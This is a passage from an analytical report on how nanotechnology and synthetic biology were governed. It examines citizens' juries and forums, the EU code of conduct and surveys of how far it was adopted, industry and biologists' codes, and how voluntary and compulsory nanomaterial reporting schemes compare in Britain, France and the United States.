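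The experiment is good evidence against simply handing out balanced leaflets, but weaker evidence against public engagement, because the subjects read two paragraphs alone at a screen and never questioned an expert or argued with anyone.

### The NanoJury

Britain had tried a much more intensive approach, a citizens' jury, in the summer of 2005. After the rows over mad cow disease and genetically modified crops, British officials had come to favour "upstream" engagement, which means consulting the public before a technology is on sale. Greenpeace UK, a Cambridge University nanoscience centre, The Guardian and a research centre at Newcastle University organised the jury in Calderdale, West Yorkshire.

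The organisers picked some jurors at random from the electoral roll and found others through community organisations, because they wanted people who rarely have a say in science policy. *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement* (Singh) gives the number recruited as 25. *Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007), a review of six British exercises, gives the number of jurors as 16, so some may have dropped out. The jurors spent eight evenings on young people and crime, a subject they chose themselves, and then ten sessions on nanotechnology. Each witness spoke for up to 15 minutes, left the room while the jurors worked out their questions, and then came back to answer them.

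NanoJury UK's *Our provisional recommendations* lists the jurors' recommendations and the level of support for each. The jurors wanted manufacturers to label nanoparticles in plain English and test them as new substances. They also wanted more openness about where public money went, and more of it spent on health and environmental problems. Only a minority backed looser ethical controls or letting poor people set the prices of new technologies. The jury did not ask for a moratorium, although a witness from the campaigning organisation ETC Group had argued for one.

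At the launch in September 2005, Adrian Butt, who chaired the committee that coordinated nanotechnology policy across government, promised to discuss the recommendations and report back. Richard Jones, a physicist involved in the project, wrote in *Nanojury UK*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, that Butt seemed pleased that the jury had come close to endorsing existing policy. Butt warned that such exercises would not "by themselves directly determine policy". The trade department promised a response "in the short term", but Singh reported in 2008 that it had neither sent one nor explained why.

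Even a sympathetic minister would have found the recommendations hard to act on. *NanoJury UK* (2005) reported from the launch that no part of government considered broad questions, such as the direction of research spending, its responsibility. Parr, the Greenpeace scientist who had initiated the jury, conceded in the same paper that the recommendations could look like "a mixture of the obvious and the implausible". He was more struck that nobody on the jury's expert oversight panel could give an overview of what Britain was spending on nanotechnology and why.

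The jury's more practical proposals weren't new either. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had called for safety testing and labelling a year earlier, so any later rule on testing or labelling would be hard to credit to the jury.

The other British exercises had much the same trouble. Four of the six published their costs, which totalled about £530,000. By mid-2007 only one exercise had received a formal response. In that exercise, 13 residents of east London considered the use of nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. The Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology* describes the exercise. The agency was a partner from the outset, but only one of the residents' 12 recommendations dealt specifically with cleaning up land.

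Gavelin and colleagues link the silence to a mismatch between departments. The government's science office was the main funder, but many of the recommendations were for the environment department, which had not helped design the exercises.

Public engagement can influence a decision when the body making the decision also asks the questions. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, held workshops on nanotechnology in healthcare before deciding which research to invite bids for. Participants favoured prevention and early diagnosis, and were uneasy about devices that would both diagnose and treat a patient automatically. The council took these views into account in its call for proposals. This is probably the clearest British example of engagement about nanotechnology changing a decision, though the decision was about which research to fund rather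 than how to control a hazard.

### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The American exercise was larger. It followed the model of the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of citizens questions experts and then writes agreed recommendations for parliament. *National Citizens’ Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how 74 people at six sites, from New Hampshire to California, spent March 2008 discussing the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. The organisers recruited them through newspaper and internet advertisements and paid each $500. The panels roughly matched the population, but were somewhat more liberal and better educated.

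Each participant received a 61-page briefing, met with their local group for two full weekends and joined nine two-hour online sessions with the groups at the other sites. Each group then wrote its own report. All six groups were worried about whether regulation would be effective, and five wanted funders to prioritize treating disease over enhancing healthy people.

Participants became more cautious over the course of the forum. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%, a net change of about 12 of the 74 people. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of deliberation from that of the briefing. Support for publicly funded research fell but stayed strong, which suggests that organisers can inform the public and still keep its support.

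*The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* reports that the organisers told recruits the aim was to produce recommendations for policymakers, yet the forum had no formal link to any policymakers. No agency had agreed to consider its results. Guston arranged a briefing for the congressional nanotechnology caucus in March 2009, and the Colorado participants wrote an open letter to their representatives. Neither is known to have changed a law or a budget.

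The forum also had a mixed effect on trust. Hamlett and colleagues reported that participants felt more effective and more trusting. Cobb later analyzed two beliefs separately and found that participants had become more confident in their own ability to deliberate but less convinced that policymakers listen to people like them.

*The National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Philbrick and Barandiaran, 2009) treats the exercise as proof that the method can work across three time zones and within American political norms. That conclusion is fair, but it concerns only logistics and the quality of the discussion.

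### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, also at Arizona State, tried to influence research without going through government. As a doctoral student, Fisher spent about three years in a Colorado engineering laboratory that grew carbon nanotubes. In 2009 the NSF began funding a larger version, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which sent ten doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities into 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. Each student spent about 12 weeks in each of two laboratories.

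The students met researchers regularly and worked through a current decision with them, such as which chemical to use. They asked the same four questions each time: what choice has come up, what considerations bear on it, what the alternatives are and what might follow from each. The discussions were meant to raise questions about safety or social effects during ordinary technical work, while the researcher could still choose differently.

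Fisher and others reported some practical changes, including a reconsidered choice of catalyst, safer handling and disposal of materials, and occasionally a new research idea. These changes were small, but they took place at the bench, where workers are exposed to the materials. CNS-ASU said one of its main achievements was showing that such collaboration leads researchers to "productive, reflexive decisions", roughly those made with their wider consequences in mind.

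It is hard to say how many of these changes would have happened anyway. Most of the evidence comes from case histories, often written by the person who prompted the change. The laboratory heads had agreed to host a visitor who would question their choices, so they were probably more open to such questions than most. A student who adopts a safer solvent after weeks of conversation may also go back to the old one when the visitor leaves.

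SynBERC, an American synthetic biology centre that the NSF funded from 2006, was less willing to host social scientists. Its plan included a social science programme from the start, and the anthropologist Paul Rabinow led much of it. Rabinow complained that the biologists showed little interest in his team's work on security and preparedness, and within about five years he had lost the leadership of the programme. The biologists, in turn, questioned how useful the work was. Putting the two groups in one organisation wasn't enough to make them collaborate.

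### Better decisions, more trust?

Supporters of engagement think it should not be judged only by changes in policy. Gavelin and colleagues argue that its influence is usually indirect: scientists rethink their assumptions, officials hear concerns they had not considered, and citizens learn how decisions are made. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, who evaluated the NanoJury, called it a successful first step and thought its balanced conclusions should reassure scientists and businesses that the public would not dwell only on risks.

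The claim of indirect influence has some merit. The jurors did master an unfamiliar subject, and two of their complaints, about patronising experts and obscure spending, were hard to dispute. But an organiser would also claim indirect influence if there had been no influence at all. The 2007 review found no evidence that the British projects had built public confidence, either among participants or more widely. This finding carries more weight because the review came from Involve, an organisation that promotes public participation, and one of the review's contributors had coordinated Cambridge's part in the NanoJury. Some supporters credit engagement with preventing a backlash, but the NanoJury's verdict received only one short article in the national press, in the newspaper that sponsored the jury.

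Critics such as Singh, who wanted more from engagement, object that it did not shift power. The NanoJury's organisers chose the witnesses and made nanotechnology the subject, and officials were free to ignore the verdict. openDemocracy thought the jury's conclusions were sensible but warned against using engagement merely to head off controversy.

A government could have a duty to reply to 16 unelected people from Calderdale without being bound by their recommendations. Gavelin and colleagues recommended that institutions explain within a reasonable time what they would and would not take forward. This would have taken little effort and provided the evidence now missing, a record of which recommendations changed a plan.

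### After nanotechnology

The NSF renewed the Arizona State centre in 2010, and its funding ended mid-decade. In an annual report, the centre had said its major conceptual achievement was validating anticipatory governance as "a richly generative strategic vision". That fairly describes its influence on other scholars, who have applied the approach in new fields. Guston's publications, listed in Arizona State University's *David H. Guston*, include a 2018 roadmap for gene drives and a 2024 paper on human genome editing. Funders also took up some of the approach. The British research council adopted a similar framework for "responsible innovation" in 2013, and the European Union made the idea a theme of its research programme from 2014 to 2020.

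Citizens' forums have also continued since the nanotechnology funding ended. ECAST, a network that includes Arizona State and Boston's Museum of Science, has held them on climate, oceans and asteroids, and NASA paid for the one on asteroids. Organisers have tried to bring decision-makers closer to the discussion. Issues in Science and Technology's *Need Public Policy for Human Gene Editing, Heatwaves, or Asteroids* describes a 2017 forum on extreme heat where more than 70 Phoenix residents sat at tables and local and state officials moved among them. In October 2026 ECAST's *Policy & Outcomes* announced another forum, on the future of American science, for more than 225 people in Boston, Charleston and Phoenix. All of these forums are still advisory, whereas a community can refuse when developers ask it to consent to a mosquito release.

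## Surveys and interviews on codes of conduct

Codes of conduct cost less than citizens' forums and address the researchers and firms who handle the materials, but a code can't do much if those people have never heard of it. There is survey evidence on whether they had heard of the code the European Commission issued in 2008, but nobody seems to have asked them about most of the other codes in nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

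### The European code

The European Commission adopted its code for nanotechnology research in February 2008 as a recommendation to European Union (EU) member states. Recommendations have no legal force, but the Commission had little power to make binding rules on research. According to Nanowerk's *The EU code of conduct for nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2013), a dossier from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, the original idea was an international instrument, but countries could not agree on one.

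The full text is in the European Commission's *A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2009). It has seven principles:

- **Meaning:** the public should be able to understand the research, which should serve people's well-being.
- **Sustainability:** research should be safe and ethical, and should not threaten people, animals, plants or the environment.
- **Precaution:** researchers should anticipate possible harms and take proportionate precautions.
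- **Inclusiveness:** everyone with a stake in the research should be able to take part in decisions about it.
- **Excellence:** research should meet the best scientific standards.
- **Innovation:** governance should encourage creativity and growth.
- **Accountability:** researchers and their organisations should remain accountable for the social, environmental and health effects of their work on present and future generations.

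Under the code's more specific guidelines, funders should ask for a risk assessment with every nanotechnology proposal and should not fund work that could violate fundamental ethical principles, such as making artificial viruses that might cause disease. The strictest clause, on precaution, is that researchers should avoid work that involves putting "nano-objects" into the human body, food, toys or cosmetics until studies of long-term safety exist. Long-term evidence on a drug comes partly from giving it to people, so this clause, read literally, would have stopped much of nanomedicine, which the Commission itself went on funding.

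The Broker's *EC code of conduct for responsible nanotechnology* judged the code broader than other voluntary codes in the field, partly because of its open commitment to precaution and its list of research that nobody should promote. National governments were less enthusiastic, and in September 2008 their ministers invited member states to "take note" of it. The Commission had asked governments to report each year on what they were doing about the code, but Nanowerk found no support for that request, possibly because governments had done almost nothing.

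### Who had heard of it

NanoCode, an EU-funded project with partners in eight European countries, Argentina and South Africa, set out in 2010 to learn how far the code had spread. *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices* (Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini, 2010) compared the partners' reports on their own countries. Many national programmes had similar aims to the code, but governments had generally neither adopted nor recommended it. The overlap was mostly in things governments were already doing, such as consulting interested groups and attending to safety. The clauses on monitoring and those ruling out certain research were generally missing.

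The project then surveyed people who planned, managed, funded or regulated nanotechnology research. *Stakeholder's Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct for Nanosciences & Nanotechnologies* (Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda, 2011) analysed 304 responses from August to October 2010, along with interviews and focus groups involving about 150 people.

| Question | Number who answered | Yes |
|---|---|---|
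| Had you heard of the code before this survey? | 298 | 52% |
| Is it an appropriate way to put its principles into practice? | 237 | 75% |
| Do you know of any government measures to promote it? | 246 | 20% |
| Has your organisation adopted it? | 118 | 21% |
| Do your organisation's policy guidelines or mission statement mention it? | 175 | 8% |

The 52% averages two very different groups. In most countries the project invited a few dozen selected experts, and in the countries other than France with large nanotechnology programmes, 84% of respondents knew the code. In France it invited about 1,000 people, many of them ordinary laboratory scientists, and only about 30% of those who replied had heard of the code. The French figure is more useful because the code was meant for those scientists. Even 30% may be too high, because only 116 people replied and they were probably more interested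 than those who didn't. Several respondents who knew the code said they had never read it.

The adoption figure needs even more care. Grobe and colleagues give it as about 20% of participants, but 186 of the 304 did not answer the question. If none of the 186 belonged to an organisation that had adopted the code, the share would be 8%. Participants whose organisations had adopted it would have had little reason not to say so, so the true share is probably closer to 8% than to 20%.

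Some of the answers were also wrong. Of the 92 people who replied when asked about their own government, 41% said it had adopted the code, although only the Netherlands had formally done so at the time.

None of this measures conduct. Only 14 people said that their organisation's guidelines or mission statement even mentioned the code, fewer than the 25 who said that their organisation had adopted it.

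An experiment in software development suggests that even reading a code may change little. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and two colleagues at North Carolina State University gave software developers and students a set of ethical dilemmas from work. Participants asked to consider a professional code of ethics made much the same decisions as those who had not seen it. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the result doesn't settle what a code does in a real workplace, but the experiment does compare people with and without one. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with the nanotechnology code.

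### Why so few organisations adopted it

Hardly anyone objected to the code as a whole. Six of the seven principles had more than 80% agreement. The exception was accountability, which 17% of respondents rejected overall and 22% rejected in countries with large nanotechnology programmes. One respondent asked, "Do you want to make Albert Einstein responsible for the atomic bomb in Hiroshima?"

Richard Jones, a physicist who had taken part in the NanoJury, put the objection more carefully in a 2009 piece on Soft Machines. He argued that scientists often can't predict how others will use their discoveries, and may have little influence over those who do. If a nanomaterial harms people, the main responsibility lies with whoever exposed them to it. He conceded that scientists are happy to take credit for the benefits of past discoveries, which makes it awkward to disown the harms. He proposed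 instead that scientists have a duty to think about possible consequences, listen to other points of view and warn of possible problems. Researchers could carry out that duty even though they can't foresee every effect of their work.

The wording caused extra trouble in translation. Nanowerk notes that the English "accountability" doesn't suggest a legal obligation, whereas the German term left this unclear. German government bodies and large research institutions wanted the principle changed before discussing adoption further. So a principle that most respondents accepted could still block the code, because some objectors ran the institutions that would have had to adopt it.

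The Commission's 2007 draft had three principles: precaution, inclusiveness and integrity. *Responsibilisation phenomena* (Ruggiu, 2014) shows that respondents to the public consultation suggested the accountability clause and the provisions on food, which were two of the most disputed parts of the final text.

The most common reason organisations gave for not adopting the code was that they already had another one. Of the 146 people who answered, 61% said their organisation applied other codes or guidelines, from company safety policies to general rules on research integrity. This is a reasonable excuse if the other rules covered the same issues, but some clearly did not. Fifty respondents said their organisation did nothing to ensure that its research was consistent with the European code.

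People also wanted incompatible revisions. Most (69%) found the code too general and asked for guidelines on particular uses, while another group wanted it to cover all of science. More than half said voluntary codes need "teeth", including two thirds of the 33 business respondents, although many interviewees preferred rewards to penalties.

Ruggiu blames much of the weak response on poor communication. The code sat in an annex behind pages of bureaucratic preamble, its principles did not match its guidelines, and its restriction to research made scientists feel that they were carrying everyone else's responsibility. This explanation is plausible for the French laboratory scientists, most of whom had never heard of the code. But nearly every respondent in Germany and the Netherlands knew the code, and only the Dutch government adopted it, so better publicity would not have removed the German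 objection.

The Dutch also made research funding conditional on following the code, which the Commission's text had only suggested. Nanowerk reports that the national research funder had to require grant recipients, by contract, to follow the code in their nanotechnology work. A researcher who signed such a contract had a legal obligation, as American biologists did after 1976 if they wanted NIH grants. There seems to be no published audit showing whether any Dutch experiment changed as a result.

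Dorbeck-Jung (2011), in *Soft regulation and responsible nanotechnological development in the European Union*, also saw problems with the effectiveness of soft rules for nanotechnology, and studied workplace safety in the Netherlands, where employers already had a legal duty to protect their workers. Guidance on nanomaterials can help employers meet such a duty, but no similar law backed most of what the European code covered.

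### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews let people explain their opinions, though they can't show how common those opinions are. For the open-access study *Conversations About Responsible Nanoresearch* (2011), Kamilla Kjølberg and Roger Strand of the University of Bergen used the code as the starting point for conversations with nanotechnology researchers. They sorted the reactions to the code into six types and identified three broad ideas of what responsible research means. If researchers disagree that much about what "responsible" means, they are committing to different things when they sign the same code.

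*The notion of 'responsible development' in new approaches to governance* (Kjølberg, 2010), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, concludes that researchers' awareness of their own values matters as much as dialogue with others. It also argues that the new approaches to governance were a step towards more responsible development, because people across the field had become willing to debate what responsibility means. That willingness is progress only if debate is itself part of the goal. The thesis says that products kept reaching the market and innovation went on "relatively unaffected".

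The *NanoEthics* editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021) summarises later interviews in which Adam Kokotovich and colleagues asked 20 American researchers working on nanotechnology for food and farming about their motives. The researchers saw responsible innovation as a way to improve people's lives, but also to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Because the threat of a lawsuit depends on liability law, some of what looks like voluntary good conduct may partly be a response to binding law.

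### What became of the code

The Commission had planned to revise the code every two years. Its first review, in 2009 and 2010, drew 49 responses. About 19 respondents said they were applying the code, a much higher share than in the NanoCode survey, though such a small group was probably self-selected. Three quarters of respondents thought the code should not be limited to research. The revision failed, and by 2013 Nanowerk no longer expected the code to be revised.

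Political support for a soft approach was weakening too. According to *The consolidation process of the EU regulatory framework on nanotechnologies* (Ruggiu, 2015), the agreement between the Commission and the European Parliament on flexible, experimental rules ended in 2009, and the Parliament wanted firmer law.

NanoCode still finished its work, producing a plan for reforming the code and, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a self-assessment tool called the CodeMeter. In the survey, 83% of respondents had said such a tool would help. By March 2012, a few months after the tool was ready, the Commission was preparing a broader recommendation on "responsible research and innovation", which would extend the code's principles to all technologies and to production as well as research.

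*The past and future of RRI* traces that idea to worries about nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when critics feared harm and promoters feared the kind of public resistance that biotechnology had met. The EU research programme that began in 2014 covered it under headings such as public engagement, open access, gender equality and ethics. This answered the complaint that the code singled out one field. But the new headings were even more general than the old principles, and the code's most specific restrictions, such as the one on nano-objects in baby food, did not obviously fit under any of them. *From Nano to Quantum* repeats the criticism that the whole movement for responsible development was mostly conversation. The EU research programme that began in 2021 no longer had a dedicated funding strand for the subject.

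The European Commission's *Code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2008) never formally ended. The EU Monitor entry gives its last day of validity as 31 December 9999, the date the register uses for documents with no expiry.

### Codes for companies

The Responsible NanoCode was one of two other instruments meant for businesses. The Royal Society, the fund manager Insight Investment and the Nanotechnology Industries Association began work on it in Britain and published it in 2008. According to the trade publication Envirotech Online, the working group that wrote it included BASF, Unilever and Tesco, as well as academics, the consumer organisation Which? and a trade union. Its seven principles covered matters such as who on a company's board was responsible for nanotechnology, how the company protected its workers and what it told the public. The code gave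 examples of good practice but set no standard that an auditor could check, and there seems to be no public count of the companies that followed it.

The Nano Risk Framework, which the chemical company DuPont and the American campaign group Environmental Defense published in June 2007, was much more demanding. A company using it describes a material and its intended use, follows the material from manufacture to disposal, and collects data on its hazards and on who might be exposed. Where data are missing, the company assumes something close to the worst case. It then decides whether and how to proceed, records its reasons, and reviews the decision when new information arrives.

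DuPont tried the framework on three materials. One was a nanoparticle form of iron that engineers can inject into polluted groundwater to break down solvents. DuPont decided not to use it at its own sites until someone had established what the reactions would leave behind. This is better evidence than anything in the NanoCode survey because it includes a specific decision and the reason for it. But it is one company's account of its own conduct, and a cautious firm might have waited even without the framework.

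DuPont also had its own toxicology laboratory, unlike a start-up with ten employees. Unions and environmental groups rejected the framework before it was final, arguing that voluntary schemes would delay regulation. The two partners, however, had said they wanted government rules as well.

### Codes for biologists

Synthetic biologists came close to adopting rules with a penalty attached. Stephen Maurer and colleagues at the University of California drew up proposals for participants to vote on at the field's second international conference, at Berkeley in May 2006. The boldest was for researchers to boycott DNA suppliers that did not screen orders. Others included a confidential hotline for safety concerns and a duty to investigate and report dangerous behaviour.

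Just before the meeting, more than 30 civil society organisations, including ETC Group, published an open letter against the plan. They argued that scientists with a stake in the field should not write its rules, and called for public debate and government oversight. The vote did not take place, and the organisers put a milder declaration online instead. It's hard to say how much the letter mattered, because many of the scientists were also reluctant to vote. The boycott would have tested self-governance, since customers can hurt a supplier without help from the state. The gene synthesis companies wrote their own screening codes three years later.

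Amateur biologists wrote codes of conduct in 2011 at meetings in London and San Francisco, with help from the Wilson Center. Each code is a short list of principles, such as safety, transparency and peaceful purposes. The European version also includes accountability, but limits it to one's own actions and upholding the code. This limit avoids most of the trouble the Commission's wording had caused.

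The Wilson Center's 2013 survey found that few amateurs worked alone or had facilities for dangerous organisms. There was no earlier survey to compare it with, so it can't show that the codes made a difference, although it is sometimes taken as a sign that the community governs itself well. The shared laboratories where many amateurs work probably have more influence than the codes, because a laboratory can refuse to admit someone who ignores its safety rules.

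The US government also considered how far to trust scientists' self-restraint. In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically made genome, and President Obama asked his bioethics commission to review the field. In December the commission made 18 recommendations, favouring "prudent vigilance" over a moratorium or a new regulator. It asked the government to coordinate the agencies involved, look for gaps in how risks are assessed before any release into the environment, and promote ethics training for researchers in fields such as engineering. Several recommendations had an 18-month deadline.

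In 2012 the Wilson Center put a scorecard online that tracked progress on each of the commission's recommendations. When the 18 months were over, it listed most of them as unfinished or not begun. The scorecard couldn't show whether an agency acted because of the commission or would have done so anyway. But it relied on documents that anyone could check, which made it harder to mistake good intentions for adoption, as many NanoCode respondents had.

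## Voluntary and compulsory reporting of nanomaterials: the counts

Compliance with a reporting scheme is easier to check than compliance with a code of conduct, because a firm has either filed a report or it hasn't. Britain asked firms to report the nanomaterials they handled, France required them to, and the United States asked in 2008 and then made reporting compulsory in 2017. These schemes are probably the closest thing to a natural experiment on voluntary and compulsory rules for nanotechnology, although they also differed in other ways.

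### Britain and the United States ask

Britain's environment department, Defra, wanted evidence on which to base any later controls. It sent its plan for a voluntary reporting scheme to more than 120 organisations and received 37 replies (Defra, 2009). The scheme ran for two years from September 2006 and invited companies and academic researchers to submit what they knew about the physical properties and toxicity of their nanomaterials. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* quotes the minister responsible as saying it was "critical" that as many as possible take part.

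*Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that Defra had received six submissions by April 2007 and believed more were on the way. A year later the count was nine. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) reported that Defra had received nothing new that quarter and was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies. By late 2008 the count had reached 11, nine from industry and two from academia. The plan for the scheme had drawn more than three times as many replies.

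The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried harder, writing to, telephoning or meeting more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations before it opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. The basic part of the programme gave firms six months to send information they already had on their materials' properties, hazards and uses, who might be exposed, and safety precautions. Firms could also join an "in-depth" part and sponsor new tests.

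By the July deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials. By 8 December, 29 had reported on 123. Only four companies had agreed to the in-depth part, and all of them offered carbon nanotubes or a similar carbon particle. EPA concluded in its interim report, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2009), that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

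EPA also estimated how much the programme had missed by compiling a list of materials that seemed to be on sale, using Nanowerk's database of suppliers and the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products. Firms had not reported about 90% of the materials on this list. The list included foreign suppliers and some products outside EPA's remit, and it counted different sizes of the same substance separately. But even if half the materials on it were not for sale in America, the programme would still have missed about 80% of the rest.

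The gap is smaller if one counts chemicals instead of separate materials. Of 91 established chemicals that seemed to be on sale in nanoscale form, 28 appeared in the submissions, though for 13 of these firms had reported only research samples. (This count leaves out nanotubes and other substances that EPA treated as new.)

EPA nevertheless called the programme successful. The Environmental Defense Fund, the campaign group that had written the Nano Risk Framework with DuPont, disagreed in a press release, *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009). The group had the better case, because EPA had set out to learn about hazards and very few submissions included a toxicity study.

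### France orders

French law has required an annual declaration since 2013. It covers anyone who makes, imports or distributes to professional users more than 100 grams a year of a nanomaterial, and asks for the substance, the quantity and the uses. The environment ministry runs the register, called R-Nano, with the health and safety agency Anses. Its latest annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), gives figures for every year so far:

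| Year of declaration | French firms and other bodies declaring | Declarations | Tonnes made or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 670 | 3,409 | 494,462 |
| 2014 | 1,490 | 10,417 | 397,131 |
| 2019 | 1,216 | 10,122 | 399,717 |
| 2025 | 1,092 | 9,799 | 339,905 |

The number of declarants more than doubled in the second year, so many firms had evidently missed or ignored the first deadline. The number has since fallen by about a quarter. Some firms may have merged, left the market or stopped declaring. Others may have reformulated their products to avoid having to declare, which would be a real change in conduct, but the totals can't show whether any did.

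The register also covers fewer exotic new materials than its totals suggest. Five groups of substances, including silica and carbon black, account for 99% of the tonnage made in France. Every distributor in a supply chain files a separate declaration, even for the same material. Pesticides are the most commonly declared type of product, so many of the declarants are probably farm suppliers distributing products made by others.

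### The United States orders

In January 2009 EPA said it would consider using its legal powers to fill the gaps its voluntary programme had left. It did not finalise the resulting rule until January 2017, and the rule took effect that August. According to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, each company must report once on each material, covering its identity, production volume, manufacture, uses and releases, and any health and safety data the company already has. Companies had a year to report what they had made or processed in the previous three years.

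Few companies reported under the rule. EPA counted 37 manufacturers and processors that had reported since 2017 in its 2024 request to renew the rule, *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. By May 2024 it had received 89 notifications, two of them in the last 12 months of that period, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2025) in *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on U.S. Developments*. The compulsory rule therefore reached only eight more companies than the voluntary programme, if the trade associations in the voluntary programme are counted as companies. It also produced fewer notifications than the number of materials that companies had reported voluntarily.

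Exemptions explain much of this. The rule exempted some small manufacturers, materials without "unique or novel" properties, and anything a company had already reported to EPA as a new chemical since 2005. That last exemption removed hundreds of materials, including many carbon nanotubes. An older provision of the same law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, requires a company to notify EPA before it makes a new chemical for sale, and EPA has reviewed almost 300 such notices for nanomaterials since 2005. Adding these to the 89 gives nearly 390 compulsory filings over almost 20 years, about three times the voluntary count.

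### How much difference did compulsion make?

Britain and France have economies of about the same size, so their schemes are the most natural to compare. France had 670 declarants in its first year, about 61 times the 11 submissions Britain received in two years. The French figure is 23 times the 29 participants in the American scheme, and more than 100 times after adjusting for the size of the American economy.

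Compulsion can't explain the whole difference in counts. The French register includes distributors, whereas the voluntary schemes were aimed mainly at manufacturers, importers, users and researchers. It covers carbon black and silica, which a British tyre or paint company in 2006 may not have considered nanotechnology. It also opened more than six years after the British scheme, when more products were on sale.

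Even on the deliberately harsh guess that nine in ten of the French declarants were distributors or handled only such familiar materials, and that the market had doubled in the meantime, about 33 declarants would remain, three times the British total. Definitions and timing would then explain most of the ratio, but compulsion would still have made a sizeable difference. EPA's estimate of what it had missed supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on comparing countries or years.

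The American rule of 2017 drew few reports even though it was compulsory. Its exemptions explain part of that, but there is no recent estimate of how many firms should have reported, so nobody can tell how many ignored it. France has at least some visible enforcement. Inspection des installations classées (2025) records a visit to an ink maker's plant near Rouen to check compliance with the nanomaterial rules, a year after a previous visit. A legal duty seems to produce a fuller count when it has few exemptions and someone checks compliance.

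### Why firms did not volunteer

Confidentiality was a worry. Many of the companies that reported to EPA marked some of their information as confidential, and EPA's list of what other countries' voluntary schemes had shown to be necessary included confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. When the British scheme opened, edie's *Defra seeks to clear up tiny problem* suggested that organisations might be reluctant to hand over their expensive research.

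Cost mattered too, especially to small firms. EPA estimates that a report under the 2017 rule takes about 107 hours and costs around $7,700. The voluntary programme asked for similar kinds of information, and companies that supplied it got little in return.

In January 2010 a House of Lords committee found that food companies were reluctant to discuss their nanotechnology research because they feared a bad public reaction. It recommended a confidential database of this research and wanted participation to be compulsory because Defra's voluntary scheme had failed.

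In America, volunteering could also create legal trouble. EPA noticed that 18 of the reported materials might count as new chemicals, which companies must notify the agency about before making them for sale. Technology Law Source (2009), a law firm's blog, remarked that several companies should be relieved by EPA's disclaimer that its report was not a regulatory finding. EPA used the submissions to follow up with several makers of nanotubes and related materials that needed to file. This was good for oversight, but it gave companies with compliance problems a strong reason not to volunteer.

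Some firms may have failed to report because they did not understand what Defra wanted, rather than because they refused. Defra itself recommended in 2008 that the scheme's aims and data requirements be "more clearly articulated" (Technology Law Source, 2008).

### Did the voluntary schemes teach regulators what to ask?

Defenders of voluntary schemes argue that a regulator who knows little about an industry will write bad rules for it, and that an informal trial is a quick way to learn. EPA argued along these lines, saying that in under a year the programme had supplied information the agency would not otherwise have had and had helped it work out how to structure any later requirements.

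The follow-up with the nanotube makers was a practical result, and the French register shows the problems a poorly designed form can cause. Anses found in 2020 that the register's data were of low quality and its requirements too lax. Until 2022, suppliers at the top of the supply chain could answer some questions about a substance's identity with "information unavailable", and their customers then carried the same gaps into their own declarations.

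But the American trial doesn't seem to have made the later rule any easier to follow. In a 2017 letter, *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule*, a group of trade associations asked EPA to delay the rule again because the final guidance had not appeared and companies had sent in many detailed questions. The saving in time was also short-lived, since the compulsory rule came eight years after the interim report. Most of that delay fell after the voluntary programme had ended, so the programme can't fairly be blamed for all of it. France went from passing its law to opening its register in two and a half years.

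### What happened to the data

None of these figures shows that anyone breathed in less dust. A company can comply fully with R-Nano and change nothing in its factory.

French public bodies entitled to the register's data have requested extracts about 28 times since 2013, for studies of workers' exposure (to titanium dioxide in construction, for instance), for epidemiology and for research on controlling industrial risks. The law also allows the government to demand information on hazards and exposure from anyone who files a declaration, but in 13 years it has never done so.

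The register therefore describes substances better than it describes who comes into contact with them. In Anses' *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025), an expert committee concluded that the data on uses, workplaces and conditions of exposure are fragmentary. Santé publique France, which monitors workers exposed to nanomaterials, still calls the number of people potentially exposed "undetermined" in its *Report on the EpiNano National Program*. The Anses committee recommended separate declarations for each site, and wanted the staff responsible for preventing risks to complete them so that they would be linked to the company's safety policy.

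The public learns even less. The ministry publishes the names of substances and their general uses but keeps quantities, trade names and customers confidential by default, so a shopper can't use the register to find out which nanomaterials a sunscreen contains.

American agencies that want to renew a compulsory survey must state how they have used the answers. EPA's 2024 statement lists possible uses of the nanomaterial reports, such as assessing risks and deciding whether to act on them, but gives no example of actual use. An agency would normally describe any success in such a statement, though the omission doesn't prove that the reports went unread.

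None of the schemes required firms to run new toxicity tests. American companies already had to tell EPA about evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The Environmental Defense Fund reviewed the notices posted for 2004 to September 2008, except those for late 2004, which were missing, and found eight about nanomaterials (*Shining a (partly shaded) light on nanomaterials that present “substantial risk”*). A company that hasn't tested its material has nothing to report under this requirement, and may therefore prefer not to test.

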